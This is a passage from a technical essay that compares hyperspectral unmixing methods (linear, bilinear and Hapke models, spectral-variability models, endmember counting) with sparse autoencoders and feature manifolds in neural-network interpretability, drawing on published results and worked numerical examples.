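For a third scene, Zhao and colleagues stood a plastic board beside the printed squares, so that light bounced off the board onto the paper. They included the board's spectrum as an endmember. The linear method assigned the board between 64% and 86% of each pixel, although no pixel contained any of it. They then left out the board's share and rescaled the three colours to add up to 1. Over the five mixed patterns, the linear method's average error was 0.19, compared with 0.08 for a bilinear model. Dropping the sum-to-one constraint reduced the linear method's error to 0.10, so most of the gain didn't require a nonlinear model.

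Clay powders were much harder to unmix. For *A Multisensor Hyperspectral Benchmark Dataset For Unmixing of Intimate Mixtures* (2023), Koirala, Rasti and colleagues weighed out 325 mixtures of up to five clays in steps of one seventh and measured them with 13 sensors. X-ray measurements confirmed that the powders were well mixed. Both the linear model and Hapke's placed many three-clay mixtures on an edge of the triangle whose corners are the pure clays, so they missed one of the clays entirely.

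Koirala, Das and colleagues, in *A Critical Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Unmixing for Intimate Mixtures*, compared eight methods on four of the sensors. These are the abundance errors, in percentage points, for five of them:

| Method | AisaFenix | ASD | PSR-3500 | sCMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear least squares | 19.3 | 21.3 | 18.1 | 29.3 |
| Linear, minimum volume | 22.1 | 21.4 | 14.6 | 17.4 |
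| Polynomial | 22.8 | 33.1 | 20.3 | 22.6 |
| Multilinear | 19.0 | 12.6 | 17.9 | 32.3 |
| Hapke | 21.1 | 33.5 | 18.7 | 29.1 |

Guessing that every sample contains 20% of each clay would give an error of about 21 points, so many of these results are little better than a guess. Poor endmembers aren't the main cause, because the data included pure samples and VCA found them to within about 2 degrees on average. VCA supplied the endmembers for every method in the table except minimum volume.

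Hapke's model probably did well on the ice and sand because the grains were nearly uniform in size. The clay grains were irregular and ranged from a few micrometres to a few hundred, which violates the model's assumptions. Small differences in sample height also rescaled the spectra from the handheld sensors, and none of the mixing formulas compared was designed to handle that. Another approach is to learn the shape of the data from examples rather than modelling the physics. *Nonlinear spectral unmixing using Bezier surfaces* fits curved surfaces to clay mixtures of known composition, but the method needs training samples spread evenly over the whole range of mixtures.

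### Testing before choosing a model

A nonlinear model can also make unmixing less accurate where the mixing is linear. Dobigeon and colleagues simulated images under four mixing models and unmixed each with several methods. A method built for the nonlinear Fan model had an error of 0.134 on linear data, and a linear method had the same error on data from the Fan model. They therefore describe tests for finding the nonlinearly mixed pixels first.

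One test uses a polynomial model:

y = M a + b (M a) ⊙ (M a) + w

If b is zero, the mixing is linear. The test estimates b for each pixel, squares it and divides by the variance expected under linear mixing. A large result suggests nonlinear mixing.

The other test doesn't require a particular nonlinear model. It compares a pixel's distance from the flat surface through the endmembers with the noise. In the two-material example, the surface is a line, and the pixel (0.50, 0.54) lies 0.056 from it. With noise of 0.01 in each band, that would be more than five standard deviations. But an analyst who underestimates the noise will get false alarms. Even a distance well above the noise doesn't establish nonlinear mixing, since a missing material or a change in lighting would also move the pixel off the line. The test also misses any nonlinear effect that moves a pixel along the line.

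The polynomial model can imitate most bilinear models. In the simulations with pure pixels, a Bayesian version had errors between 0.004 and 0.021 on all four kinds of image, but those images all came from formulas close to the model's own. On the clays, a simpler version did worse than linear least squares on three of the four sensors.

More flexible models carry a greater risk, because an unrestricted function added to M a can equal y − M a and so fit the pixel perfectly for any abundances, right or wrong. Only limits on the function's form and size can favour one answer over another. K-Hype penalises the size of its function, but the function can still include the effects of a missing material or a calibration error. Chen, Zhao and colleagues warn that a learned mixing function may fail without enough physical constraints.

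A curved surface can fit data better than a plane of the same dimension even when the mixing is linear, because it has more freedom and can follow some of the noise. In a French woodland scene described by Dobigeon and colleagues, a curved surface reduced the reconstruction error from 0.0084 to 0.0079. They take this as clear evidence of nonlinear mixing, but a 6% reduction is weak evidence without a comparison on data known to be linear.

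### The nonlinear part of SAE error

An SAE's reconstruction error could also come from missing components or from a wrong mixing model. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, the study mentioned earlier, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the activation predicted part of this error. They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

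They fitted the linear function on 150,000 activations from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 and tested it on another 97,000. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, with the number of active latents held fixed, wider SAEs had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the SAEs got wider. If the trend in the middle layers continues, making SAEs wider will never remove the nonlinear error in those layers.

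Engels and colleagues suspect that the linear error contains features the SAE hasn't learned yet, while the nonlinear error mostly doesn't. To check this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. Each part of the error affected the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

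They also replaced the one-pass encoder with gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit, and kept the same atoms. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The encoder therefore seems to account for little of the error, at least compared with a greedy solver that uses the same number of active latents.

This evidence doesn't establish that the network combines features nonlinearly, because an SAE can produce nonlinear error from perfectly linear data. Suppose a feature has a strength of 0, 0.3 or 1, and its latent has a threshold of 0.5 but is otherwise exact. The error is then 0, 0.3 or 0 times the feature's direction, respectively, and no linear function of the strength gives those three values. Limiting the number of active latents has a similar effect because it drops weak features. Engels and colleagues found less nonlinear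 error in SAEs with more active latents, as expected under this explanation, but more active latents might also help an SAE approximate curved structure.

Another of their results favours linear mixing. A linear function predicted the squared length of the activations almost perfectly, as they would expect if activations were sums of many nearly perpendicular features.

### Magnitudes, products and interference

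Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, provide stronger evidence against purely linear features. Csordás and others (2024), cited by Engels and colleagues, found "onion-like" representations in these networks, where the size of a vector carries information that its direction doesn't.

Suppose two words have directions d_A and d_B, and a network stores the first word at full strength and the second at a tenth. "A, then B" becomes d_A + 0.1 d_B, and "B, then A" becomes d_B + 0.1 d_A. An exact SAE returns the same two latents for both, so a list of active latents loses the order. A threshold above 0.1 also loses the second word. The vectors are still sums of directions, but a feature's strength now encodes the word's position rather than how strongly the feature is present. It is unclear whether large language models do this, since those experiments used synthetic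 tasks.

Features could also interact like surfaces in a bilinear scene. If features A and B have strengths a and b, the activation might be

h = a d_A + b d_B + ab d_AB

An SAE can represent the last term with an extra latent that is active only when A and B occur together. If A is French and B is law, this latent would look like a feature for French legal text, and it might well be one. Remote-sensing analysts call a product of two spectra a virtual endmember because no material corresponds to it. Networks have no equivalent test of whether a component is real, except perhaps whether later layers use it separately.

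Costa and Tolooshams also study products of coefficients, but theirs appear in the squared length of a reconstruction, which is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts plus a cross term for every pair of active atoms. In SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with separate encoder and decoder weights, the cross terms added up to 40 to 50% of the squared length in absolute value, and to about 15 to 25% after positive and negative terms canceled. During training, the overall overlap between atoms rose while the overlap weighted by how the atoms were used fell from its peak, so cosines alone would have made interference seem to be getting worse.

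These cross terms don't imply nonlinear mixing, because squaring any sum of overlapping vectors produces them, and the spectrum of a linearly mixed pixel is such a sum.

### Computation in superposition

A network needs a nonlinear operation to produce a term like ab d_AB, and it has a limited number of neurons for such operations. Computation in superposition is the idea that a network can compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, if few of those functions are needed at a time. This would make features harder to separate by studying neurons, because each neuron would take part in many computations.

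A toy model that Dan Braun and others introduced in 2025 seemed to be an example. It had 50 neurons and appeared to compute ReLU for 100 separate inputs, most of them zero at any time. Its error was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the other 50. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so that network's error is 1/12, or 0.083, per function.

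Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trace this advantage to a side effect of the design. The model stores its 100 inputs along fixed random directions that aren't quite perpendicular, so a little of each input leaks into the outputs for the others. This makes training equivalent to fitting

y = ReLU(x) + M x

where M is now the matrix of leaks. The neurons could lower the error by correcting the leaks, which is a linear task.

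Without M, the trained network no longer beat 0.083 on sparse inputs. With a random M, its advantage grew as the leaks got larger, up to a point. A network trained with leaks also lost its advantage as soon as Bhagat and colleagues continued training it without leaks. A network they built by hand from M alone beat 0.083 but did not beat the trained network, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

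The result removes one example of computation in superposition but leaves the general idea open. An unnoticed linear term made the network look better at nonlinear computation than it was, whereas in the scene with the plastic board, a linear method misclassified reflected light as a material.

### A change of space for activations

Remote sensing analysts often know the pure spectra but can't trace the light's path, whereas researchers studying a network can read every operation from its weights but don't know its features. As in DINOv2, each layer of Gemma 2 adds its outputs to a running total, so the nonlinear operations happen within the parts being added. Engels and colleagues used this structure to predict some of an SAE's nonlinear error from SAEs on the preceding parts, though each of those SAEs explained only 4 to 14% of the error.

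Hapke's conversion works because its formula is known, can be inverted, and recovers quantities that combine by addition. Some steps in a network meet these conditions. Normalisation divides an activation by a number that the researcher can record and multiply back. At the output, a typical language model turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, and taking logarithms recovers the scores up to a shared constant. Suppose a model chooses between two words with equal scores, and two features each add 2 to the first word's score. That word's probability rises from 50% to 88% and then to 98%, so the second feature seems to matter much less. The log-odds rise from 0 to 2 and then to 4, which shows that the two contributions are equal.

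ReLU has no inverse, because it maps both −1 and −3 to 0. A researcher doesn't need one, because the values before the ReLU are available. Each is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, plus an offset.

But these conversions only undo single operations. If the features inside an activation don't already add up, the conversions don't reveal a space in which they do. Treating the product of each pair of features as an extra component would restore linearity, as it does for bilinear pixels, but 4,096 features form about 8.4 million pairs. Most pairs probably have no interaction worth representing, so the practical problem is to find the ones that do.

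Researchers could look for such pairs with four inputs: one with neither feature, one with only A, one with only B, and one with both. If features simply add up, then

h(both) − h(A) − h(B) + h(neither) = 0

In the bilinear formula above, this difference is ab d_AB. It resembles the addition test of Klindt and colleagues, but it also cancels any constant offset. There is no sensor noise to estimate, but the inputs may differ in other ways, such as length or word order, and those differences would also leave a remainder. Averaging over many sets of four inputs would reduce the remainders that vary from one set to the next.

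The same test could evaluate a learned change of space. A flexible enough function could make almost any set of training examples look additive, just as a flexible mixing model can fit a pixel's spectrum with the wrong abundances. The change of space would be more convincing if it reduced the difference for pairs of features it was not trained on.

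## Materials whose spectra vary and features with internal structure

The methods so far give each material one fixed spectrum, but a real material's spectrum varies. A roof is brighter on the side facing the sun, wet soil is darker than dry soil, and asphalt gets lighter as it ages. Water vapour and dust also vary across a scene, and atmospheric correction can only estimate their effects. *Spectral Variability in Hyperspectral Data Unmixing* (Borsoi, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2020) groups the causes into atmosphere, illumination and terrain, and differences within the material itself, such as those between plants of one species grown in different conditions.

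An algorithm with one spectrum per material has to represent this variation as mixing. Suppose a pixel contains only material C from the toy image, with spectrum (0.5, 0.5), but light shade lowers it to (0.4, 0.4). Under the sum-to-one constraint, the only exact solution is 7% A, 36% B and 57% C, which assigns 43% of the pixel to materials that aren't there. With hundreds of bands an exact fit is unlikely, but the variation still causes errors in the other materials' abundances. Borsoi and colleagues add that algorithms then tend to use too many endmembers per pixel.

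The remedies let the endmember matrix differ from pixel to pixel:

y_n = M_n a_n + w_n

where n is the number of the pixel. With six materials and EMIT's 285 bands, each pixel supplies 285 equations for 1,710 spectral values and six abundances. Every remedy therefore has to restrict M_n, and they differ mainly in how.

### Bundles of spectra

A bundle is a set of spectra for one material. Multiple endmember spectral mixture analysis (MESMA) takes one spectrum from each bundle, fits the abundances, and repeats this for every combination. It keeps the combination with the smallest error:

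minimise ‖y − a_1 m_1(k_1) − … − a_p m_p(k_p)‖²

where k_1 is the choice from the first bundle, and so on.

If C's bundle includes the shaded spectrum (0.4, 0.4), MESMA can find the right answer for the shaded pixel. But C's ordinary spectrum also fits exactly, with the wrong abundances, so the error alone can't distinguish the two fits. A preference for fewer materials would select the right one here. Such ties are rarer with more bands, but each spectrum added to a bundle creates more wrong combinations that could fit well.

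The number of combinations also grows quickly. Twenty spectra for each of six materials give 64 million combinations per pixel. Zhou, Rangarajan and Gader (2017), in *A Gaussian mixture model representation of endmember variability in hyperspectral unmixing*, note that analysts may therefore have to shorten their libraries, which is laborious. One variant of MESMA tests random combinations and averages the resulting abundances.

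### Scaling factors and perturbations

The extended linear mixing model (ELMM) multiplies each endmember by a factor ψ that can differ between pixels:

y = ψ_1 a_1 m_1 + … + ψ_p a_p m_p + w

In *Hyperspectral Unmixing using a Structured Linear Mixing Model with Additive Spectral Variability* (Brezini, Deville and colleagues, 2026), these factors represent differences in lighting and terrain. A factor of 0.8 for C correctly explains the shaded pixel.

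However, the pixel's spectrum can determine only the products ψ_k a_k. For the toy pixel P, these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The abundances could equal these values, with every factor equal to 1, or they could each be one third, with factors of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6. If all the materials in a pixel share one factor, the sum-to-one constraint resolves the ambiguity, because dividing the products by their total gives the abundances. If each material has its own factor, choosing a solution requires a further preference, such as one for factors close to 1.

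The generalised linear mixing model (GLMM) also has a separate scaling factor for every band. Any material whose spectrum contains no zeros can then match any pixel. For example, scaling the spectrum of pure A by 2.4 in the first band and 0.77 in the second gives P.

The perturbed linear mixing model (PLMM) adds a vector to each endmember instead of multiplying it. Thouvenin, Dobigeon and Tourneret (2015), in *Hyperspectral Unmixing with Spectral Variability Using a Perturbed Linear Mixing Model*, write it as

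y = a_1 (m_1 + d_1) + … + a_p (m_p + d_p) + w

with new perturbations d_1, …, d_p in every pixel. They call the problem ill-posed and add three penalties to the reconstruction error. The first favours similar abundances in neighbouring pixels, and the second can keep the simplex small or the endmembers near known spectra. The third is γ/2 times the squared length of all the perturbations, which keeps the variants close to the reference endmembers.

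The third penalty can't identify which material varied. For fixed abundances, and as long as no spectrum becomes negative, setting the derivative to zero gives

d_k = a_k r / (γ + a_1² + … + a_p²)

where r = y − M a is the part of the pixel that the reference spectra leave unexplained. Every perturbation in the pixel points in the same direction, and its length depends only on the material's abundance. The formula divides up the error without separating, say, a dry lawn from a shaded roof.

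For the shaded pixel, the third penalty favours the wrong answer, because the mixture of A, B and C needs no perturbation, while pure C needs one of (−0.1, −0.1). For the result to be pure C, the other two penalties would have to outweigh the third, which could happen if the neighbouring pixels are clearly C.

### Probability distributions

The normal compositional model treats each material's spectrum in a pixel as a random draw from a Gaussian distribution. If material k has mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k, the pixel also follows a Gaussian distribution, with

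mean = a_1 μ_1 + … + a_p μ_p

covariance = a_1² Σ_1 + … + a_p² Σ_p + D

where D is the covariance of the noise. The spectra can still differ in every pixel, but all pixels share the same means and covariances. This limits the model's freedom by using information from the whole image. A common kind of variation, such as a change in brightness, also costs less than an unusual one of the same size. PLMM's penalty treats both alike.

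A single Gaussian is sometimes too simple to describe a material's spectra. Zhou and colleagues give the example of painted metal sheets on a roof, whose different tilts produce several clusters of spectra, so they use several Gaussians per material. A mixed pixel then follows a mixture of Gaussians with one component for each way of choosing one Gaussian from every material. Three materials with one, two and three Gaussians therefore give six components. The blind version of their method first looks for regions of pure pixels, so it relies on the pure-pixel assumption again.

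### The structured additive model of 2026

Brezini and colleagues split each perturbation into an upward and a downward part:

y = a_1 (s_1 + u_1 − v_1) + … + a_p (s_p + u_p − v_p)

The reference spectra s are the same throughout the image, while u and v are nonnegative and differ between pixels. u and v each have their own penalty and upper limit. The difference between two nonnegative vectors can be any vector, so the model is close to PLMM with limits on the perturbations. The model has no penalty on the abundances or the size of the simplex.

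The team also changed the starting point by running VCA on random parts of the image, grouping the resulting spectra by material, and taking the mean or median of each group. They used this starting point for all the methods they compared. This approach still needs enough pure pixels.

The simulated image in the table below contains solar panels, roof tiles and grass, with spectra from field measurements and noise at 30 decibels. The true abundances in the real scenes are unknown, so for those scenes the table shows the mean angle between each pixel and its reconstruction. All the methods started from group means, and the last row shows whichever of the team's two algorithms did better on the simulated image.

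| Model | Abundance error, simulated | Reconstruction, Houston | Reconstruction, Jasper Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMM | 0.0875 | 0.21° | 0.51° |
| GLMM | 0.0871 | 0.10° | 0.29° |
| PLMM | 0.3843 | 0.82° | 2.23° |
| Structured additive | 0.0855 | 1.48° | 4.17° |

Apart from PLMM, the methods' abundance errors differ by only about 2%, while their reconstruction errors differ by a factor of 15. The two kinds of error were measured on different images, so they can't be compared directly. But GLMM's near-perfect reconstructions are poor evidence of accuracy, since it can fit any pixel with almost any material. Brezini and colleagues warn that wrong spectra multiplied by wrong abundances can still give a good reconstruction. For the real scenes they rely on the maps, and in Houston their method separated asphalt from concrete better than ELMM or GLMM did.

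The new model's lead is small on this simulated image but clearer on a second one with five materials, where its abundance error was 0.083, against 0.099 for both ELMM and GLMM. The starting point could matter as much as the model. On the first image at 20 decibels, ELMM had an error of 0.103 when started from plain VCA. Starting it from group medians instead reduced the error to 0.093, while keeping the VCA start and switching to the new model reduced it only to 0.099. PLMM's very poor results may be partly due to its settings, because the team used fixed values for it but considered nine values for each of their own penalties.

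### Features with more than one dimension

A feature in a network can also have many versions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, replace the usual sum of directions with a sum of small subspaces:

h = V_1 f_1 + V_2 f_2 + …

Each matrix V_i has only a few columns, and the vector f_i gives the feature's position in the subspace they span. A feature is called irreducible if no rotation or shift separates it into two independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. For example, a feature for places might split into latitude and longitude, which could vary independently, and a feature for dog breeds might split into one direction per breed.

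To find irreducible features, they grouped the atoms of an SAE by cosine similarity and examined each group's contribution to the activations. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each formed a circle in calendar order. Experiments that changed the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggested that these models use the circles for calendar arithmetic, such as adding days to a weekday.

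Someone mapping vegetation may not care whether a leaf is in the shade, and can treat the resulting variation in its spectrum as a nuisance. But a weekday feature in a neural network is of little use unless we know which day it represents, so the task includes recovering the position within the feature's subspace.

The positions between the days on the circle may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that words for early and late times move the activation towards the previous or next day, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on three language models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation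 around the circle barely changed the model's predicted hour, but pushing it in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer. The model's later activations and output changed little near each day and quickly between days. In ordinary text, activations clustered at the seven days, with empty gaps between them. When a sentence left the day uncertain, the activation mostly moved in or out along a day's direction rather than towards the next day.

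In unmixing terms, the weekday feature looks like a bundle of seven spectra with a scaling factor, so a continuous perturbation model would allow activations that don't occur. Seven ordinary latents could represent it well, although a list of them wouldn't show the calendar order. Weekdays are only one concept, and colours or temperatures may vary more smoothly. Steering in a late layer also changed the output more gradually, but that layer may represent the model's prediction more than the day itself.

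### How many latents a circle uses

A feature's values can form a curve or surface, which researchers call a feature manifold. An SAE can tile a manifold with many latents, each covering a small part. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked whether tiling could use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features.

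A circle of radius 1 shows why it might. Four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, can reconstruct every point exactly. Most points need two of them, and the coefficients add up to 1.27 on average. With eight evenly spaced latents the average falls to 1.05, and with 24 it falls to 1.006. Adding latents therefore keeps lowering the L1 penalty, though by less and less, even after the reconstruction is perfect.

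Michaud and colleagues treat the choice as a budget. If feature i is active with probability p_i and has n_i latents, the SAE should minimise

p_1 L_1(n_1) + p_2 L_2(n_2) + …

where L_i is the loss on that feature and the numbers of latents add up to N. They assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). In one simulation of the second case, a single manifold absorbed so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them found only 3 million features.

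The real values of α and β are uncertain. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the team measured a β of about 0.05. Scaling laws for language models give very indirect evidence for an α between 0.07 and 0.34. At the upper end of that range, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find about six times as many features. The team also infers an α of 0.5 to 0.7 from how often the latents of some Gemma SAEs fire. But the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, seem to give a negative α under their formula, which would point to the harmless case.

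The strongest evidence against severe tiling comes from features that vary in strength as well as position. When their distance from the centre ranged from 0.5 to 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension, one for each sign. A circle spans two dimensions, so it would need only about four. The SAEs for Gemma 2 also had few live latents with nearly identical neighbours, whereas heavy tiling should produce many. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether severe tiling occurs in real networks.

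### Recovering a manifold from its latents

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold and is active together. In shattering, different latents cover different parts of the manifold and rarely fire together. In dilution, which lies between the two, many latents overlap and no small group is enough to span the manifold.

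Five kinds of SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B showed mostly dilution. Reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than it has dimensions. To represent calendar years, most SAEs used some latents for the last digit and others for the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model to find such a group without knowing the concept beforehand. The model gives each pair of latents a coupling that is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they tend not to, after accounting for all the other latents. Latents with strong couplings of either sign form a group. This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, along with a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping by cosine similarity, the method that found the weekday circle, failed in their comparison, which used only nine latents from three manifolds. The team considers this kind of recovery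 unreliable because some latents respond to several things.

Tiling could also explain part of the disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds, since many sets of latents can cover the same circle. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that latents that change between seeds still lie in recurring low-dimensional subspaces. However, these latents contributed little to reconstruction and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording. The result is therefore better evidence for interchangeable directions than for important manifolds causing the instability.

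Another approach is to learn the groups during training, as the grouped SAEs from *Structuring Sparsity* do. Fel and colleagues call the groups blocks and the SAEs block-sparse featurizers. One version keeps the k blocks with the longest coefficient vectors and sets the others to zero. Coefficients within a block can be positive or negative, so a block can represent a whole circle.

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested one version on artificial data with 128 features, half of them straight lines and half curved. They measured what share of each feature's variance its best match recovered.

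| Method | Features independent | Features correlated |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, best grouping after training | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Blocks did better than grouping latents afterwards, especially when features were correlated. But some features still split across two blocks, and which ones split changed with the seed. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one of ten runs, so the splits seem to come from training rather than the features themselves. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90% on the correlated data. In the image networks DINOv3 and CLIP, most features were still split across several blocks.

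### The remedies applied to networks

An ordinary SAE, such as those Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained on Claude 3 Sonnet for *Scaling Monosemanticity*, already includes ELMM's scaling factors, because a latent's strength corresponds to the product ψ_k a_k. There is no obvious need to separate the two factors in a network. Adding GLMM's separate factor for every dimension would be harmful, because one latent could then reproduce almost any activation.

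Bundles correspond to groups of latents, which researchers have built after training using cosine similarity or the Ising model. The studies above don't test MESMA's rule that only one member of each group may be active. That rule would suit the seven days of the week, but the analyst would still have to find the groups, and a concept with several subtypes could produce the same pattern of exclusion.

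No published SAE appears to use PLMM's free perturbations with a penalty that keeps each variant near a reference direction. The earlier formula suggests that applying PLMM directly, with latent strengths in place of abundances, would fail because every active latent would receive a share of the same reconstruction error, so the perturbations wouldn't show which feature had varied.

A more promising version would restrict each feature's variation to a few directions that all activations share:

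h = f_1 (w_1 + B_1 c_1) + f_2 (w_2 + B_2 c_2) + …

Here w_i is the reference direction, the columns of B_i are the allowed variations, and a penalty keeps the vector c_i short. The penalty is the main difference from a block-sparse featurizer, and it might let w_i represent what all weekdays have in common while c_i represents the particular day. Nobody seems to have tried this either.

The closest existing penalty limits a block's dimensions but doesn't keep variants near a reference. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) penalises the sum of each block's singular values, so that a wide block can shrink to the size its feature needs. The unmixing method IP-NMF similarly penalises the total variance of each material's estimated spectra. An automatic limit would be useful because Jerpelea and Ananthram failed to train featurizers with a mixture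 of block sizes. Depending on the selection rule, either large blocks were selected even for simple features or small blocks were selected too often.

Modeling features as distributions has been only partly tested. Fel and colleagues derive block sparsity from a simple distribution in which each block is usually inactive and, when active, is equally likely to be anywhere within a ball. Zhou and colleagues use several Gaussians per material, which would be impractical for a whole activation. If 20 features were active and each had seven Gaussians, there would be about 8 × 10¹⁶ combinations. The normal compositional model avoids this by using one Gaussian per feature, but it doesn't seem to have been tried on superposed features.

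With blocks, flexibility again conflicts with a determinate answer. If training finds the best solution, a wider block reconstructs at least as well as a narrower one, and a block with as many dimensions as the activation could reproduce every activation by itself. Fel and colleagues therefore chose the width by description length, which counts both the information needed to store the coefficients and the remaining error. On DINOv3 this favoured features of about two to four dimensions. Even at the right width, rotating the directions within a block leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the data can determine the subspace but not its axes. A good reconstruction also does not guarantee that a block groups examples meaningfully. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) adds guidance from the objects in the images during training.

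## How many endmembers, and how many features

Variation within materials also makes it unclear how many endmembers a scene has. A shaded roof could count as a version of "roof" or as a separate endmember. Most unmixing methods need the number of endmembers in advance, and an SAE needs a dictionary size and a sparsity level.

### Counting directions above the noise

Unmixing researchers usually estimate the number from the eigenvalues of the image's covariance matrix, which measure how much the pixels vary in different directions. With the sum-to-one constraint, a simplex of R endmembers has only R − 1 dimensions. If the noise has variance σ² in every band, the eigenvalues are

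ρ_k + σ² for the R − 1 directions that contain signal

σ² for all the others

where ρ_k is the variance of the signal in direction k. Counting the eigenvalues above σ² and adding 1 gives R.

In practice the noise eigenvalues spread out because an image has a limited number of pixels. *Estimating the Intrinsic Dimension of Hyperspectral Images Using an Eigen-Gap Approach* (Halimi, Honeine and colleagues, 2015) uses a result from random matrix theory that, with L bands and N pixels, the largest noise eigenvalue is about σ²(1 + √(L/N))². For 224 bands that is 1.3σ² with 10,000 pixels but 6.2σ² with 100, so noise in a small image can look like signal. The method measures the gaps between successive eigenvalues and stops counting when the gaps become small.

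An older approach, virtual dimensionality, computes the eigenvalues twice, once with the mean spectrum subtracted and once without. Noise averages to zero, so subtracting the mean shouldn't change its eigenvalues. Light from a material has a positive mean, which makes the eigenvalues larger when the mean is left in. The HFC test, named after Harsanyi, Farrand and Chang, counts the eigenvalues that differ significantly between the two sets, at a false-alarm rate the analyst chooses. A variant called NWHFC first rescales the data to make the noise uniform. *Unsupervised Diffusion and Volume Maximization-Based Clustering of Hyperspectral Images* (2022) warns that virtual dimensionality is highly sensitive to its settings and to small changes in the pixels.

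HySime has no settings to tune. It predicts each band from all the others and treats the unpredictable part as noise. Then it chooses the subspace that minimizes the total error from the signal lost in dropped directions and the noise included in kept ones. As a result, it keeps only directions with more signal than noise on average.

Because of that average, HySime can miss rare materials. Suppose a mineral appears in 10 of 10,000 pixels and shifts their spectra by 0.1 in a new direction, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.005. The shift is 20 times the noise in those pixels, but the signal power in that direction averages only 0.00001 over the image, below the noise power of 0.000025, so HySime would drop the direction.

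All these methods tend to undercount when there are many endmembers. Halimi and colleagues simulated images with 15 minerals. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 decibels, the median estimates were 12 for their method, 9 for HySime, and 4 or 5 for NWHFC. At 50 decibels, the estimates were 15, 14, and 8 or 9.

### Between 10 and 34 endmembers at Cuprite

The Cuprite mining district shows how far estimates of the number of endmembers can differ on a real scene. Chein-I Chang's *Virtual dimensionality for hyperspectral imagery* (SPIE) gives results for several false-alarm rates, and Zhu's *Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2017) lists the numbers that other papers assume. The studies don't all use the same part of the scene.

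| Source | Method | Endmembers |
|---|---|---|
| Halimi and colleagues | Eigenvalue gaps | 26 |
| | Earlier random-matrix test | 31 |
| | HySime | 20 |
| | HFC | 18 to 22 |
| SPIE | HFC on reflectance | 22 to 34 |
| | HFC on uncorrected radiance | 15 to 29 |
| Bioucas-Dias and colleagues | HySime | 18 |
| *Hyperspectral Unmixing* | Numbers assumed in papers | 10, 12 or 14 |

The US Geological Survey has identified at least 18 minerals in the area, so Halimi and colleagues consider HySime and HFC more accurate here than their own method. But a count of at least 18 doesn't rule out 26. Even the minerals are hard to count because, as Zhu notes, some variants of kaolinite have nearly identical spectra.

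None of these methods can count superposed features. Chang's pigeonhole argument assigns each source its own band, so HFC can't return more sources than bands. Counting covariance eigenvalues and adding 1 gives at most one more source than bands, which is also N-FINDR's limit. For the pentagon, the covariance matrix has only two eigenvalues, whether the plane contains two features or five. Activations also lack the sensor noise that would separate real directions from empty ones. The methods could still estimate how many dimensions a small group of features occupies.

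### Unmixing at several levels

In *Hyperspectral Unmixing Hierarchies*, Garrett, Vishnu and colleagues connect the uncertain number of endmembers with two other problems: materials vary, and endmembers become less distinct as the analyst adds more of them. Using fewer endmembers leaves more variation within each one. Their solution is to unmix the scene at several levels of detail at once, linked by a hierarchical abundance sum constraint:

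a_parent = sum of the abundances of its children

In the toy image, B and C could have a common parent, D. Pixel P has abundances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, so at the coarse level it is half A and half D. If D's spectrum is (0.38, 0.32), the coarse level reconstructs P exactly. Pixel Q is half B and half C, so the coarse level reconstructs it as pure D, giving (0.38, 0.32) instead of (0.4, 0.35). At the coarse level this difference is variation within D, which the fine level represents as a different mixture of B and C.

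Each level has its own spectra and has to reconstruct the whole image. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors at all levels, plus the sparsity term mentioned earlier. For each parent, the network, called BLUTH, calculates a fraction x from the pixel's spectrum, then gives x of the parent's abundance to one child and 1 − x to the other. If a pixel is 60% vegetation and x is 0.75 for trees, the result is 45% trees and 15% grass.

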